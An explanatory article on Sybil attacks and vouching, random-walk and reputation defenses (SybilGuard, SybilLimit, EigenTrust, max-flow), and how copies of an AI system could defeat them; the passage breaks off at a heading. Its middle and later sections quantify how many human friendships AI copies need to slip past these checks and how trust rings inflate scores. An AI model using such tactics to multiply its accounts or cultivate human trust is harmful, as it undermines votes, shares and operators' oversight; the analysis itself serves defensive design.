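# Vouching and social-graph defenses against fake identities when AI copies can vouch for each other

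## Fake identities, vouching and minds that can be copied

Many online systems give each participant one vote, one payment or one rating. This works only if the operators can tell whether two accounts belong to the same participant. In vouching schemes, existing members recommend newcomers. Social-graph defenses use records of who trusts whom to find clusters of accounts with few ties to everyone else. Computer scientists developed both with human cheats in mind, but AI systems now hold accounts too, and many copies of one system can run at once.

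Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (programs built on language models that act on a user's behalf), shows that accounts can far outnumber the people behind them. Agents post, comment and vote there, and they earn a score called karma. Within days of the site becoming widely known at the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that they could read its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a short script could have added millions more. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with an ordinary web request.

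The figure of 88 agents per owner is an average, and a handful of owners may have held most of the agents. The 17,000 is a count of accounts, and one person can open several. Karma scores were also unreliable. One agent whose record Wiz printed had a karma of 502,223 and 18 followers, but for a time anyone on the internet could write to the database, so the score may not have come from votes. Wiz was lenient about the ratio of agents to owners and attributed it to the youth of the field.

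The damage one actor can do with many accounts depends on what the system divides among them. Suppose 1,000 people share a fund equally and one of them opens another 1,000 accounts. That person now holds 1,001 of the 2,000 accounts and collects just over half the money. In general, if honest people hold *n* accounts and one actor holds *s*, the actor's share is *s*/(*n* + *s*), which approaches the whole as *s* grows. In a majority vote, the actor decides every ballot once *s* exceeds *n*. Averages are just as easy to manipulate. If twenty customers rate a shop at two stars and its owner adds sixty five-star ratings, the owner raises the shop's average to 4.25.

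### What Douceur proved

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, and they call each of the actor's identities a Sybil identity. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the standard treatment, concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store one another's files. These networks rely on redundancy to keep files safe. A user who leaves a file with three strangers can still recover it if one of them disappears, unless all three are the same machine under different names.

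Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual machine or its owner, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key it uses. In his model, all messages travel through a shared network, so participants see only identities. Without a trusted authority, a participant can decide whether to accept an identity either by testing it directly or by relying on already accepted identities to vouch for it.

A direct test sets a task that one entity could not do twice at the same time, such as a computing puzzle with a deadline. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can solve ρ puzzles and so present ρ identities. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker could gain an unlimited number of identities by solving puzzles one after another on the same machine.

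Vouching does not repair the weakness. Douceur considers a rule that admits any identity for which *q* accepted identities vouch. Once accepted, a group of *q* attackers can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. A single attacker with the resources of *q* + 1 minimally equipped participants can do the same by passing the direct test *q* times and having the resulting identities vouch for the rest. If the rule requires five vouchers, a machine six times as powerful as the weakest one is enough. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a new identity to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest participants and a threshold of ten, that attacker can obtain 100 identities.

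A system without an authority can keep Sybil identities out only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test each other at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur argued that no large network could meet these conditions.

The alternative is an authority, and some systems rely on one without their designers noticing. A storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on the body that assigns those addresses, and Douceur warned that a proposed privacy change to addressing would undermine one such design. Even with an official certifier, somebody still has to make sure that each entity gets only one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for doing so.

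For AI agents, the result matters most where nobody is in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs every agent in its own system can count them. In what the report calls open environments, persistent agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, which is close to the situation Douceur modeled.

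### The trust graph

Douceur's proof applies to participants who are strangers to each other. He deliberately left direct links between participants out of his model, because a physical link to someone already helps to identify them. Knowing someone personally helps in a similar way, and social-graph defenses rely on this.

The trust graph has a dot for every account and a line between two dots whenever their holders trust each other. The honest region contains the accounts of honest participants, joined by many friendships and working relationships. The Sybil region contains the Sybil identities. The attacker controls all of them and can draw any number of lines among them, so this region can look as densely connected as the honest one. A line between the two regions is called an attack edge, and an honest participant has to accept it. The number of attack edges is *g*.

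Suppose one dot on the left is a seed, an account trusted from the start. A random walk starts at the seed, follows one of its lines at random to another dot, and repeats from there. Suppose also that the honest region has 1,000 accounts with ten links each to other honest accounts, and *g* is five. Then about one step in 2,000 from a typical honest account leads across to the right, and a ten-step walk crosses over about once in 200 tries. These odds are the same whether there are ten Sybil identities or ten million, because the walk can cross only through the same five links. But if *g* rises to 5,000, one step in three leads across.

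The central idea behind SybilGuard and SybilLimit, the best-known defenses of this kind, is to count only the trust that an attacker has to obtain from other people, because the attacker can create fake accounts and link them to each other. The defense therefore depends on honest people being slow to trust fake accounts.

### What a signature on a key attests

The oldest widely used vouching network is the web of trust in PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a system for encrypting and signing messages. Each user keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user and check the user's signatures. An impostor can publish a key under somebody else's name, so users check one another's keys, ideally in person, and then sign the ones they have checked. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* describes signing a key as vouching for its owner's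 identity.

GnuPG is a free program that works this way. According to *Validating other keys on your public keyring* in its manual, the program by default accepts a key as valid if the user has signed it personally, or if one fully trusted key or three marginally trusted keys have signed it. The chain of signatures back to the user's own key can be at most five steps long. The user's own key serves as the seed, so each user has a separate view of the network.

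GnuPG also separates a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person it names. Each user assigns trust manually and privately, based on whether they think the owner checks other people's keys properly. Alice may be certain that a key is Blake's and still give no weight to Blake's signatures on other keys.

None of this limits anyone to one key. A signature ties a key to a user ID, typically a name and an email address, or to some other attribute, as a June 2026 draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, describes. If Chloe has one key for work and another for home, a friend who checks both will sign both, and each signature is correct. But if Chloe is dishonest and Alice fully trusts her judgment, Chloe can make a thousand keys under invented names and sign them all, and Alice's software will accept every one as valid. Those keys cannot validate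 further keys for Alice until she decides to trust their supposed owners. The fake keys may do little harm to people who only want to exchange private mail, but they matter a great deal if someone uses the same network to hand out votes.

Linux kernel developers still use a web of trust to establish who their contributors are. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called it outdated and neither scalable nor private. In their proposal to the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, they suggested building a replacement on cryptographic proofs that a contributor is a person. Their starting concern is malicious code, but a real person with a single account can submit that too. The reputation system they want to build on top of the proofs would have to address that concern.

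### Three claims in one vouch

Someone who vouches for an account may be claiming that a person or some other mind is behind it (personhood), that this is the only account that person or mind holds (uniqueness), or that the account behaves well (conduct). These are separate claims, and a system that records only "Blake vouches for Chloe" does not record which of them Blake made.

These claims also need different evidence. Blake can vouch that Chloe is a person after meeting her, and he can vouch for her conduct after working with her. He has almost no evidence that she has only one account, because that claim concerns every other account in the system and Chloe would not tell him about a second one. Some schemes address this by holding gatherings in many places at the same time, since a human can physically attend only one. This meets Douceur's requirement that identities be tested simultaneously,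 using attendance instead of puzzles. An online gathering would not show that an AI system has only one account, because its copies can attend in parallel.

Whether conduct or uniqueness matters more depends on what membership brings. A marketplace mostly needs evidence of good conduct. An election or an equal payment needs evidence that each actor has only one account. Good conduct can't establish that, because one actor could run a hundred polite, reliable accounts that pass every test of behavior and then cast a hundred votes.

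### Copies and per-head shares

When minds can be copied, equal shares become a problem even if nobody lies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems whose interests matter morally. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If every such mind had the same claim to a basic income as a human, an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, toward the much smaller sum that keeps a digital mind running. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would leave humans with even less, since the sum that buys a person one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. If digital minds were a large majority of the population, ordinary democratic principles would also entitle them to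 political control, including control over the stipend.

Shulman and Bostrom test possible remedies by imagining humans who could duplicate themselves. They expect that such a society would change its constitution so that people could not win elections by affording the most "voting-clones". It might make the creator of the duplicates share one vote with them. If there are *k* people, including the original, and each casts 1/*k* of a vote, copying adds no voting power. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society has to modify one person, one vote or regulate the production. A universal safety net would likewise soon need limits on reproduction. They add that closely related instances of an AI might share rights, responsibilities and even a reputation, much as a person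 today answers for what they did years ago.

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, two copies with two accounts are Sybil identities in the ordinary sense. If it is a new person, each copy has a fair claim to an account, and the problem is the rule that gives out shares per head. Either way, changing the constitution does not remove the need to detect Sybil identities, because the remedies require somebody to know which accounts are copies of which. Under the sharing rule, a copy that conceals its origin gets a full vote, and a limit on reproduction is no easier to enforce against copies that nobody can recognize.

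The practical problem doesn't depend on settling the moral status of AI. Moltbook's agents had accounts, votes and karma while that question was still open. Each AI account has a principal, the person or organization that runs it and is responsible for it, and one principal can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

Copies can strain vouching and graph defenses in several ways. They can vouch for one another with almost no effort, filling the Sybil region with links. They can befriend people, and each friendship that an honest participant records as trust adds an attack edge. They can also build trust histories, the records of age, past dealings and ratings that many systems treat as evidence of good faith, until their accounts look like those of long-standing members. Graph defenses limit the effect of mutual vouching by giving little weight to links that never touch the honest region,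 but this doesn't help against friendships recorded as trust, which increase *g* itself.

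## How SybilGuard and SybilLimit use random walks to limit fake identities

A large Sybil region attached by a few attack edges forms a bottleneck in the trust graph. Searching for the bottleneck directly is difficult because nobody holds the whole graph in a network without a central operator. Finding the sparsest division of a large graph is also NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method works in every case. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) avoids both problems by using random walks, which participants can carry out by passing messages to their own friends.

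In SybilGuard, one participant, the verifier, decides whether to accept another, the suspect. Accepting might mean storing a backup on the suspect's computer or counting the suspect's vote. The attacker may know the entire graph and can ignore the protocol's rules.

The verifier's own position matters because a bottleneck alone doesn't reveal which side is honest. Yu points out in the 2011 tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that the two regions could be mirror images of each other. An honest verifier can safely treat its own side as the honest one, and a dishonest verifier doesn't need protection.

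### Routes that merge

In an ordinary random walk, each account along the path makes a new random choice of the next link each time a walk arrives. In SybilGuard, each account makes these choices once, in advance, and keeps them in a routing table that randomly pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one. If Alice has three friends, Blake, Chloe and Dev, her table might send walks arriving from Blake to Chloe, those from Chloe to Dev, and those from Dev to Blake. Yu and colleagues call a walk that follows such tables a random route.

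Because the tables are fixed, routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay together from then on. Anyone who knows the tables can also trace a route backward, since no two incoming links share an outgoing one. If Alice's table forwards messages from Blake to Chloe, any message she forwards to Chloe must have come from Blake. So for any link and number of steps, only one route can arrive over that link after exactly that many steps. Both properties hold only among honest accounts, because Sybil identities can forward messages however they like.

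Each participant sends out a route of *l* steps and registers a public key with every account along it. Each of those accounts keeps a list of *l* lines for each of its links, and each line has room for one key. The first line holds the key of the account whose route arrived over that link at its first step, the second line holds the key of the account whose route arrived at its second step, and so on.

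To check a suspect, the verifier compares the two routes. If the routes share an account, the verifier asks that account whether its lists contain the suspect's key, and accepts the suspect if they do.

Honest participants pass this test only if their routes are long enough to meet. The required length follows from the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. If two participants in a network of a million accounts each drew 2,000 at random, they would share four on average (2,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000) and none about 2% of the time.

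Each account on a route is a friend of the one before, so the steps are not independent draws. But in a fast-mixing graph, a route's position after about log *n* steps hardly depends on where it started. A route of about √*n* log *n* steps therefore contains roughly √*n* independent draws from the *n* honest accounts. In a synthetic network of a million accounts, Yu and colleagues calculated that 95% of pairs would meet if each route had 1,906 steps.

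A Sybil identity's route can meet the verifier's route in the honest region only by crossing an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are at most *l* different routes. Each list has one line for a key from each of these routes. One attack edge can therefore get at most *l* Sybil identities accepted, or just under 2,000 in the million-account network, even if the attacker has created ten billion.

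### How often a route strays

This limit holds only if the verifier's route stays in the honest region. If the route crosses an attack edge, the attacker can make it appear to meet any number of Sybil identities. Yu and colleagues proved that a walk of length *l* from a randomly chosen honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most *gl*/*n*, wherever the attacker places the edges.

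This holds for random routes because they can be traced backward through the tables. Only one combination of starting account and first link can lead to a given attack edge at a given step. With *g* attack edges and *l* steps, at most *gl* combinations lead across, an average of at most *gl*/*n* for each of the *n* honest accounts.

The bound overstates the chance that a walk crosses an attack edge. In the earlier example of 1,000 honest accounts, five attack edges and ten-step walks, the bound is 5%, while the true chance is about 0.5%. This is because each account in the example has ten links from which a walk can start, and the bound counts an account as lost if a walk from any one of them crosses. For routes of 1,906 steps among a million accounts, the bound is 19% at 100 attack edges and passes 100% at about 525, beyond which it is uninformative. In simulations, the chance of crossing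 stayed below one half until there were about 15,000 attack edges.

SybilGuard also uses repetition to reduce the damage from stray routes. A participant with ten friends sends ten routes, one over each link, and accepts a suspect only if at least half of the routes accept it. With 2,500 attack edges in the million-account network, 99.8% of honest participants still had a majority of routes that stayed in the honest region. Most of the others had several attack edges beside them. Yu gives the example of a person with ten friends of whom only one is honest. That person appears to belong to the Sybil region, so no defense of this kind is likely to help them.

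SybilGuard's main weakness is that its limit is too high. It can accept nearly 2,000 Sybil identities per attack edge, so in a network with a million honest participants, about 500 attack edges are enough for accepted Sybil identities to match the honest participants in number. The limit still holds at that point but is too loose to protect a vote.

### Many short routes

Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long routes with thousands of short ones. In the same million-account network, each participant sends 10,000 routes of ten steps. In a fast-mixing graph, ten steps are enough to make a route's last link close to a random pick from all links in the honest region. In general, the number of routes, *r*, grows with √*m*, where *m* is the number of links between honest accounts, and the length of each route, *w*, grows with log *n*.

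An account with ten links and one routing table can start only ten different routes. SybilLimit therefore gives each account *r* independent tables, which the software generates from a single random seed, and the account sends one route under each table. The suspect registers a key only at the last link of each route. The verifier and the suspect match if one of the verifier's routes and one of the suspect's routes end on the same link, in the same direction, and the suspect's key is registered there.

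Matching links works better than matching accounts because a long random walk is equally likely to end on any link, but more likely to end at an account with many friends than at one with few. In a network with *m* links, the last links from about √*m* random walks each are enough for two honest participants to match, while a suspect with far fewer is unlikely to match.

The attacker's opportunities are easy to count. Under one table, a single attack edge leads to *w* places in the honest region where a route from a Sybil identity can end. With *r* tables and *g* attack edges, the attacker can register at most *grw* keys. The best plan, Yu and colleagues proved, is to use each of these places for a different Sybil identity. Each of the verifier's *r* last links is a random pick from 2*m* possibilities, since each link has two directions. The expected number of matches is therefore at most

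*r* × *grw* / 2*m* = *gw* × (*r*² / 2*m*).

Because *r* grows with √*m*, the part in parentheses stays constant as the network grows. The number of Sybil identities that get in this way is proportional to *gw*, and so to *g* log *n*. In SybilGuard, the number is proportional to *g*√*n* log *n*.

### The cap on each last link

With 10,000 routes per participant, some will almost certainly cross an attack edge. If there are 1,000 attack edges, the escape bound is 1% for ten-step routes, so up to about 100 of a typical verifier's 10,000 routes could cross one. The attacker controls how those 100 routes appear to end and could use them to match any number of Sybil identities.

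SybilLimit prevents this by capping how many suspects each last link can admit. A million honest suspects spread over 10,000 last links average 100 per link. If the cap were exactly 100, the 100 stray routes could admit at most 10,000 Sybil identities, or ten per attack edge. Sending more routes would not change this limit. With twice as many routes, for example, twice as many would stray, but each last link would need to admit only half as many suspects.

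The verifier doesn't know how many honest participants there are, so it bases the cap on the average number of suspects admitted per link so far. When a suspect matches several last links, the verifier counts the suspect against the link with the fewest admissions. It rejects the suspect if that link's count would then exceed a fixed multiple of the average, which was four in the experiments. A minimum value for the cap keeps the rule from being too strict early on.

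Each Sybil identity admitted raises the average and with it the cap, but these increases soon die out if few links have strayed. Suppose 1% of the links have strayed and each admits 100 more Sybil identities. The average rises by one and the cap by four. If each stray link then admits four more, the cap rises by only another 0.16. If a quarter of the links had strayed, each increase would be as large as the one before, and the cap would no longer limit the number of Sybil identities admitted. This is one reason the guarantee requires *g* to be small compared with *n*/log *n*.

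The verifier also has to choose *r* without knowing how many links the honest region contains. It uses short random routes to collect a set of benchmark accounts, nearly all of them honest, and mixes them with the real suspects. It then keeps doubling *r* until it accepts about 95% of the benchmark accounts. An attacker can make the verifier stop doubling too early only by creating false matches for honest benchmark accounts. Since the attacker can't tell these from other honest suspects, it has to help those get accepted too.

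Yu and colleagues proved that if the honest region is fast mixing and *g* is small enough, then with high probability nearly every honest verifier will accept nearly all honest suspects and at most O(log *n*) Sybil identities per attack edge. O(log *n*) means the number grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log *n*. The table compares the two systems, with figures for a million honest participants from the same synthetic network.

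| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Routes per participant | One per friend | About √*m* (10,000) |
| Steps per route | About √*n* log *n* (1,906) | About log *n* (10) |
| What has to match | Any account on the two routes | The last link of two routes |
| Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | O(√*n* log *n*), about 2,000 | O(log *n*), about 10 |
| Attack edges at which accepted Sybil identities equal honest participants | About 500 | About 100,000 |
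| Attack edges above which the guarantee fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

SybilGuard's guarantee fails above 15,000 attack edges, where a route is more likely than not to stray into the Sybil region and the number of Sybil identities accepted has no limit. In SybilLimit, that number rises steadily with *g* and reaches a million at about 100,000 attack edges, where the experiments stopped. Many systems would fail with fewer attack edges; one that tolerates dishonest accounts only up to a third of the total would reach its limit at about 50,000.

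In *Brief Announcement* (2007), Yu, Gibbons and Kaminsky expected SybilLimit to withstand about 2.5 million attack edges in a network of this size, or 2.5 for every honest user. The experiments a year later lowered this to one for every ten honest users.

Small groups get no better protection per attack edge. When Yu and colleagues ran SybilLimit on networks of 100 people, it still accepted 10 to 20 Sybil identities per attack edge. In a group that size, five to ten friendships with fake identities would be enough to let in as many fakes as there are real members.

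### Why links among Sybil identities add nothing

If a million copies of one AI system all vouched for each other, the roughly 500 billion links between them would not help them get past SybilLimit.

A Sybil identity can be accepted in two ways. The first is for its key to reach a last link in the honest region that the verifier's routes also reach. Honest accounts control the routing tables there, and following those tables inward from an attack edge for *w* steps lists every place where a key that crossed that edge can end up. The list depends only on the honest accounts' tables and the positions of the attack edges, so it is fixed before any Sybil identity sends a message. The second way is for one of the verifier's routes to stray into the Sybil region. The chance of this depends on the honest region and the attack edges, and the cap limits how many suspects each stray route can admit.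 Neither limit depends on the number of Sybil identities or the links among them.

If there are no attack edges, no Sybil key can reach the honest region and no verifier's route can leave it. So if no honest participant trusts any copy in a group, none of the copies are accepted, however often they vouch for each other. With 50 attack edges, about 500 copies get in, whether the attacker runs a thousand or a million. Douceur's vouching rule had no such limit once it had accepted enough attackers to meet its threshold.

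Yu, Gibbons and colleagues did not simulate Sybil identities or the links among them in their experiments because, as they explain in the longer technical version of *SybilLimit*, the attacker's best strategy might use an infinite number of identities. They instead assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fills every stray last link up to its cap.

### Why the designers expected few attack edges

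These limits therefore depend on *g*, the number of attack edges. Yu and colleagues defined a link as a strong social connection between people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. An attacker who wants more attack edges has to win the trust of more people in real life, which the researchers considered "quite difficult to do on a large scale". In their simulations, reaching 2,500 attack edges took about 100 attackers with 25 real friends each.

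The design also limits how attackers can gain links to honest users. Two friends who want to record a link first agree on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone, and their software uses it to authenticate messages between them. If Alice befriends an attacker named Malory, Malory can share the key with a thousand Sybil identities, but Alice's software will treat all their messages as coming over the same link. Malory could also take over honest people's friendships by breaking into their accounts. Each user therefore keeps the number of links below some constant, such as 30, so each stolen account adds at most that many attack edges. A network of hijacked computers adds no attack edges unless their owners are already members.

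The protection against sharing a key works only if Alice deals with Malory as one person. If five copies of an AI system approach her under five names and she agrees on a separate key with each, *g* rises by five. SybilGuard cannot detect that the five keys belong to the same principal.

Attack edges are also easier to obtain if the system accepts weaker relationships as links. Yu warned that ordinary online friendships do not carry enough trust, since Facebook "friends" may never have met. Exchanging keys in person or by phone is a lot of work for users, so Yu suggested inferring trust from how people interact. Two people who have video chats, write to each other regularly or discuss personal matters probably trust each other. This was a sensible way to recognize a human friendship in 2011, but a language model can now keep up regular, personal conversations with many people at once.

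### N copies with k friends each

Suppose a principal runs *N* copies of an AI system, and each copy has on average *k* human friends who record it as trusted. Then the number of attack edges is

*g* = *kN*.

If a defense accepts up to *c* Sybil identities per attack edge, and *N* copies have an average of *k* attack edges each, the defense can accept up to *ckN* copies. All *N* copies can therefore get in once *k* reaches 1/*c*, regardless of how large *N* is.

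SybilLimit's *c* is about 10, so its limit no longer excludes any copies once *k* reaches 0.1, which is one human friend for every ten copies. SybilGuard's *c* is about 2,000, so one human friend for every 2,000 copies is enough.

In a network of a million honest people and a million copies, the numbers under SybilLimit would be as follows:

| Human friends per copy (*k*) | Attack edges (*g*) | Copies accepted | Copies' share of all accepted accounts |
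|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | About 500,000 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | All 1,000,000 | 50% |

The original argument for these defenses assumed that *g* does not depend on the number of Sybil identities. This is reasonable for a human attacker, whose fake accounts do not make friends by themselves. A hundred attackers with 25 friends each have 2,500 attack edges, and SybilLimit will accept about 25,000 of their identities whether they create a hundred thousand or a hundred million. If each copy of an AI system can make its own friends, *g* grows in proportion to the number of copies, and so does the number the defense accepts.

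SybilLimit still limits the total damage when *k* is above 0.1, because it accepts at most about 10*g* copies. A thousand copies with one friend each would all get in, but they would make up only 0.1% of a network with a million honest members. The principal could then add up to about 9,000 copies without any friends, since 1,000 attack edges allow about 10,000 acceptances. To match the million honest members, the copies would need about 100,000 friendships with them, which is one for every ten members, and nobody would have to trust more than one copy.

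The figure of ten per attack edge comes from simulations where the attacker used the best available strategy and the attack edges were placed at random. In a network of researchers who had written papers together, the figure was closer to 20, and the limit there would stop binding at *k* = 0.05.

### What no method based on mixing time can do

Yu and colleagues proved that an attacker can always get an algorithm that relies only on mixing time to accept on the order of one Sybil identity per attack edge. This leaves little room for a better algorithm of this kind to accept fewer Sybil identities per attack edge and so require each copy to have more friends.

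In the proof, an attacker picks *g* honest accounts and attaches a group of *c* Sybil identities to each by a single link, where *c* is any fixed number, such as one or ten. Each group must be connected, but its internal links can take any form. This adds *cg* Sybil identities through *g* attack edges. The proof shows that if the original graph was fast mixing, the enlarged one is too, so a method that checks only for unusually slow mixing gives no grounds for rejecting the new identities.

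The argument uses conductance, which measures how narrow a graph's worst bottleneck is. For any set of accounts, some share of the set's link ends belong to links leading out of it. Conductance is the lowest such share among all sets that have no more than half of the graph's link ends. A graph is fast mixing exactly when its conductance stays above some fixed positive number as the graph grows.

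Suppose each group has ten Sybil identities, all linked to each other. Of their 91 link ends, 90 are on links within the group and one is on the link to their honest host, so the share leading out is 1/91. This bottleneck is no narrower in a network of a billion accounts than in a network of a thousand. The conductance of sets that include honest accounts does not fall much, because each host gains only a small, fixed number of links and neighbors. The conductance of the whole graph therefore falls by no more than a constant factor, even if every honest account hosts a group and the Sybil identities outnumber honest participants ten to one.

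If the attacker instead attached a million Sybil identities through one link, and each identity had ten links, only about one in ten million of their link ends would lead out of the Sybil group. That share would keep falling as the attacker added more identities. SybilGuard and SybilLimit limit attacks like this, in which the number of fakes grows much faster than the number of attack edges.

SybilLimit's guarantee of O(log *n*) per attack edge is within a factor of log *n* of the best that any such method could achieve. For a million participants, an ideal method might reduce the number of fake identities accepted per attack edge from about ten to about one. The limit would then stop excluding copies at about *k* = 1 instead of *k* = 0.1. A copy with one human friend would still get in, because in the graph it looks the same as a person who joined with one friend. The proof gives only an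 order of magnitude, so the exact threshold could be somewhat higher or lower.

The result does not cover defenses that use other information. Gatekeeper, a later protocol, makes a second assumption about the shape of the honest region, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, describes a deep connection between Sybil defense and the theory of random walks, but Yu suggested looking for other properties of the graph that a Sybil attack would be bound to disturb. Such a property would have to distinguish copies from people by the pattern of their friendships, which becomes harder as copies make more human friends. If copies' friendships followed the same pattern as people's, the graph could not be used to tell them apart.

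## Ranking accounts by the trust that reaches them

SybilGuard and SybilLimit accept or reject each suspect account. Other methods give every account a score based on how much trust reaches it through the graph. A site can use these scores to rank sellers, weight votes or decide which accounts its staff should inspect first.

### Trust that circulates

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a way to protect file-sharing networks from users who answered almost any search with a decoy file. Each user rates every download +1 or −1, and the software adds up that user's ratings for each uploader. It sets negative totals to zero and scales the rest so that each user's totals add up to one. Without the scaling, a cheat could give an accomplice a rating of a billion. The drawback of setting negative totals to zero is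 that a stranger and a known cheat get the same score.

The software then passes trust along in rounds. Every account starts with the same score. In each round, each account gives its whole score to the accounts it trusts, in proportion to its ratings, and its new score is the total it receives. A rating from a high-scoring account therefore counts for more. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. An account's final score is the share of time that an endless random walk along these ratings would spend at that account. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, treats links between web pages in much the same way, but its walk occasionally jumps to a random page.

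Trust can get stuck as it circulates among accounts. Suppose Alice and Blake are people, and X, Y and Z are copies of one AI system. Alice trusts only Blake, and Blake divides his trust equally between Alice and X. If all three copies trust only Alice, the final scores are 0.4 each for Alice and Blake, 0.2 for X, and zero for Y and Z, which no account trusts.

Now suppose the copies stop trusting Alice and form a ring in which X trusts Y, Y trusts Z and Z trusts X. In every round, half of Blake's score goes to the ring, and none comes back. All five accounts start with equal scores, so the three copies start with a combined 0.6. Their total rises to 0.7 after one round, 0.8 after two and 0.9 after four, and it eventually approaches 1, even though neither Alice nor Blake has changed a rating.

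As a remedy, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few pre-trusted accounts, or seeds, and send a fixed fraction of all trust back to them in every round. They call these accounts essential and warn against choosing any that belong to a group of cheats. The table shows the copies' combined score in the five-account example with and without this restart.

| Where 15% of trust goes in each round | Copies all trust Alice | Copies form a ring |
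|---|---|---|
| No restart | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| To all five accounts equally, as in PageRank | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| To Alice, the seed | 0.16 | 0.57 |

With Alice as the seed, about 0.085 of the total trust enters the ring in each round. Since 15% of the ring's trust leaves in each round, a unit stays for 1/0.15, or about 6.7 rounds, on average. The ring therefore holds about 0.085 × 6.7, or 0.57, of the total trust. Adding a thousand copies to the ring would not change this figure, but under PageRank's rule it would raise it, because every new account receives its own share of the random jumps.

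### Personalized PageRank and its weak point

Computer scientists call the version that restarts at chosen accounts personalized PageRank, and EigenTrust with seeds is an example. Personalized PageRank limits the ring's total score but not how the ring divides it. In the example, X scores 0.22 and Blake 0.20, so a copy outranks a person whom the seed trusts directly. If X and Y drop Z and trust only each other, X rises to 0.31 and overtakes Alice, who has 0.23, because trust then passes through X every second round instead of every third.

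*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same attack in networks where members do work for each other. The attacker adds one extra identity and reports huge amounts of work between itself and that identity. No score can exceed one, but the attacker can still collect far more work than it contributes, because members choose whom to help by comparing scores. The same would happen in a market where buyers always pick the top seller.

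In Kamvar and colleagues' own simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when 70% of users belonged to a malicious group. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later found that it withstands three natural kinds of coalition but performs poorly when two different kinds of malicious users work together.

### Why a scoring rule needs a seed

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric scoring rule is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if renaming the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so scores depend only on the pattern of links. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with an account that ranked above them.

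An attacker can defeat any symmetric rule by duplicating the whole graph. Suppose Malory ranks fiftieth in a network of 1,000 accounts and Alice ranks first. Malory creates 1,000 identities and links them to each other in exactly the pattern of the original network. Because the two halves are identical, a symmetric rule must give Alice's twin the same score as Alice. Malory now controls an account tied for first place without having created a single attack edge.

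Ordinary PageRank is symmetric, as Loiseau (2016) points out in *Network Economics*, and so is EigenTrust without seeds. Choosing Alice as the seed breaks the symmetry, because her twin is not a seed and no path leads from Alice to the duplicated half. But a seed alone is not enough, since X still overtook Blake under personalized PageRank, which has one.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Scores based on maximum flow close that gap. Each trust link gets a capacity, like a pipe, and an account's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the seed. Suppose Alice is the seed and the links have these capacities:

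- Alice to Blake, 3
- Alice to Chloe, 2
- Blake to Dev, 2
- Chloe to Dev, 4

Two units can reach Dev through Blake and two through Chloe, so Dev scores 4.

A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from Alice to Dev. The links from Blake to Dev and from Alice to Chloe form a cut with a total capacity of 4. Everything that flows from Alice to Dev has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of any of them. The largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

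Suppose Blake also trusts Malory, with a capacity of 1, and Malory creates a thousand copies with enormous capacities between them. Every path from Alice to a copy crosses Blake's link to Malory, so no copy can score more than 1, which is what Malory would have scored alone. Copies can't raise their scores by trusting each other in a ring, because flow that goes around in a circle doesn't add to what arrives from Alice.

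This protects the ranking but does not limit the copies' combined score. Stannat and colleagues point out that the method calculates each account's score separately, as if no other account were using the network. Each of the thousand copies therefore scores 1, for a total of 1,000. If members do work for each other in proportion to these scores, Malory can collect a thousand times as much work as she could with a single account. Stannat and colleagues measure such an attack by dividing the combined score of the Sybil identities by the score they would get if merged into one account. When each score is calculated as a separate maximum flow, this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

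The solution is to calculate a single flow to all recipients at once, so that the thousand copies have to share the one unit that crosses Blake's link.

### Advogato's capacities and Gatekeeper's tickets

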